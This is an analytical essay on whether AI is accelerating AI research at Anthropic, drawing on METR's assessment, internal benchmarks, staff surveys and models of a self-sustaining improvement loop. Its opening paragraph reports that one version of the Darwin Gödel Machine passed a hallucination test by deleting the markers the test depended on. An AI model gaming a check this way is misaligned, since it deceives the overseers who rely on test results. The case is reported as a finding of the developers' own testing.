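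The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the software around a language model, such as the tools it uses to open and edit files. Over 80 rounds, it raised its own success rate on a set of real programming problems from 20% to 50%. The model's weights never changed, so all of the gain came from making better use of a fixed model, which probably has a limit. When the developers tested whether the system made up results for tools it had not run, one version scored well by cheating. It removed the markers that the test relied on.

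### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs would speed up far less. The test does show a very large improvement in one part of research, reaching a target that someone else has set.

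By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A METR researcher listed possible reasons in a note published in July (METR, 2026). AI may use more than twice as much code as a person to do the same thing, and some of the code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code because nobody would have bothered to write it before. Researchers may also write some of the code for fun. People still have to review what Claude writes, and at Anthropic their reviews have become a bottleneck.

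Claude has also run an AI safety research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, and scored each method by how much of that gap it closed. Two people closed 23% in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

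Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments, from records of its researchers working with Claude, when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

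All 129 human choices had turned out badly, so a model could win by suggesting almost anything sensible. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Every model faced the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, but it is poor evidence that models have better research judgement than people.

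AI is also doing more research from start to finish. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research this way at the beginning of 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. Claude working alone may have produced less than a quarter of the progress, since the tasks it can finish may be the more routine ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

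METR tried to measure the effect on the whole company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined the company's internal data on training, computing power, staffing and test scores, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

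The main public result in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier Anthropic analysis, which did not include the newest of them, gave 1.7 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure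 were 1.3 or 3.

The index may overstate progress on messier work because its tasks are easy to check. It may also understate progress. 80,000 Hours points out that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2.

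In the part of its reasoning that it could publish, METR mostly argues against explanations other than AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it, but METR doubts that any of them could have kept it going for a year. The timing fits AI better, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to program for hours without help. Researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their own areas. One described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

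METR did not find that AI was making major advances by itself. Staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that its independent contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and adds that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

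Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish says publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed about some of it.

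Some critics think the scores are more simply explained by the size of Mythos's training run, which was much larger than those of earlier Claude models. Larger runs tend to bring a single jump in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that progress is only 1.4 times as fast after allowing for such a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the scores and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits them well. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair reply, but it means outsiders can assess only the weaker part of the case.

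Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* connects the 2024 acceleration in ECI scores with the turn to reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration belonged almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate in 2024, but they did in a very similar way in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

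A late gain from reinforcement learning should raise the pace once and then leave it roughly constant, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the models improve. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which favours help from AI as the cause, but a few months of partly hidden data aren't enough to show which of the two explanations is right.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview is also evidence against an early role for AI. The company said it could "confidently" attribute the gains it had identified to human research, without significant help from the models then available (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). METR's estimate can still be right, because it describes October 2026, and METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. But in that case, much of the year of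 fast progress has little to do with the loop.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed it.

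The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Anthropic's threshold is also unrelated to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, so a company could pass the first without being close to the second.

### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff using the best internal model estimated how much more they got done than they would have without AI. Their answers were about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

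People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust estimates that haven't been checked against measured times.

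Gains in speed can also overstate gains in value, because someone who can draw a chart in a tenth of the time may draw ten and use only one. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Careful surveys might give better estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much Mythos Preview raised their output on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, and the median estimate was about fourfold. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that an outside organisation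 question staff who understand exactly what the different measures of productivity mean.

Even an accurate figure for individuals would not be a figure for the company. Cotra works backwards from doubled progress to the speed-up that researchers would need:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still does, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times faster progress in algorithms.
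2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the output rises with the square root of the speed-up. Researchers would therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses that it would have to be about 10 times.

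Her result is close to the 12 that staff report, which she finds striking. But the agreement adds only a little support, because her assumptions allow almost any answer from 4 to well above 10. Her argument is more useful for showing that a large gain for individuals can coexist with a modest one for the company. It also shows why a constant gain wouldn't keep progress accelerating. If AI made researchers 10 times as fast permanently, progress would speed up and then gradually slow down again.

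### Comparing the loop with the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough calculation of whether the loop can sustain itself. With capability measured in ECI points, their condition is

(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). For the product of the factors to exceed 1, the research gain per point must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

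At exactly 15%, each one-point improvement in the model leads to another. The better model makes research 15% more productive, the extra research makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, and the more efficient algorithms produce a model that is another point better. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

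To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). On these figures, a gain of one point leads to another 0.59 of a point, then 0.34, and so on. Each further gain is smaller than the last, so the total levels off at about 2.4 points.

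Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and several of its inputs could change the answer:

- The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to people's work, which is only part of research. Both problems make 9% too generous.
- The 9% is an average over 16 points. The condition depends on what the next point adds, and that is probably more than the early points did, because the first coding agents were much less useful.
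- By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year instead of 3. With the same growth in research effort, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be above it.
- Research effort may have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort for the same progress would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold.

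The central estimate therefore puts the loop below the threshold but close enough to reach it. The data are too poor to rule out a much weaker loop or one that already sustains itself.

### How progress can double below the threshold

A loop that can't sustain itself can still amplify growth that comes from outside. Let ℓ be the left-hand side of the condition above. If staff and chips keep growing at steady rates and ℓ stays constant below 1, the model implies that capability eventually grows at a rate of

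(rate without the loop) / (1 − ℓ).

| Strength of the loop, ℓ | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.59 (a gain of 9% per ECI point) | 2.4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

The pace of progress doubles when the loop has only half the strength it needs to sustain itself. If the company then stopped hiring people and buying chips, progress would slow because the loop would have no outside growth to amplify. The pace also becomes more sensitive to ℓ near the threshold. In the table, raising ℓ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the pace from 2 times to 2.5, while raising ℓ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 times to 10.

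A single improvement in research tools can also double the rate of progress for a while. Suppose the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is *R*/√*A*, where *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of efficiency, and both start at 1. Doubling *R* immediately doubles the growth rate. But once *A* has quadrupled, which takes a year in this example, √*A* has doubled and the growth rate is back to its starting value.

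One fast year at Anthropic could therefore be a temporary spurt, the product of a lasting but limited loop, or the start of self-sustaining acceleration. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months, which is some evidence against a temporary spurt. However, METR changed its view of those limits several times during the assessment and is not confident in its conclusion.

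### Why Naam finds a much larger shortfall

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies but no sudden explosion. In his view, large gains on benchmarks turn into much smaller gains in real research, good ideas keep getting harder to find, and companies may need better AI just to keep their present pace.

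He bases his estimate on the model that Cunningham and colleagues developed, but their figures give a shortfall of 15/9, or about 1.7 times. He and they therefore probably disagree about the model's inputs. Two changes to the assumptions behind the 9% are enough to produce a gap like his. If people's work makes up half of research and computing power the other half, a fourfold gain in the work only doubles research output. That is 4.4% per point over 16 points, which raises the shortfall to 3.4 times. If the true gain in people's work is also twofold instead of fourfold, in line with the higher estimates in METR's survey of technical workers, research output rises by only 41%, or 2.2% per point, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger.

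Both changes are reasonable, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and that labour is only a fraction of research. So unless algorithms have improved much faster than they assume, 1.7 is closer to the smallest plausible shortfall for the period they studied than to the middle of the range.

METR's assessment, published six weeks after Naam's article, suggests a stronger loop. Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times means that ℓ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and a loop of that strength would eventually speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, ℓ would have to be about 0.4 for the new pace to last, a shortfall of 2.5 times. Naam could still be right if the acceleration is temporary, or if Ord's figure of 1.4 times is closer to the truth than a doubling. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase,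 ℓ would be about 0.23 and the shortfall about 4.4 times.

The two sides also look at different companies. In his November follow-up, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google and little or none from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. Anthropic's loop may be stronger than its competitors', or it may just look stronger because the public can see only METR's summary.

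Patel's point that a computer can check many AI research results is also a reply to the sceptics. Anthropic similarly argues that researchers advance AI mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is now very good at this kind of work. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. Both arguments give good reasons to expect the loop to strengthen, since each new model can take over more of the routine work, but they don't show that it will reach the threshold. As AI does more of the routine work, progress depends more on the choice of direction, and when Anthropic's researchers had chosen well, the models offered a better next step only one time in five.
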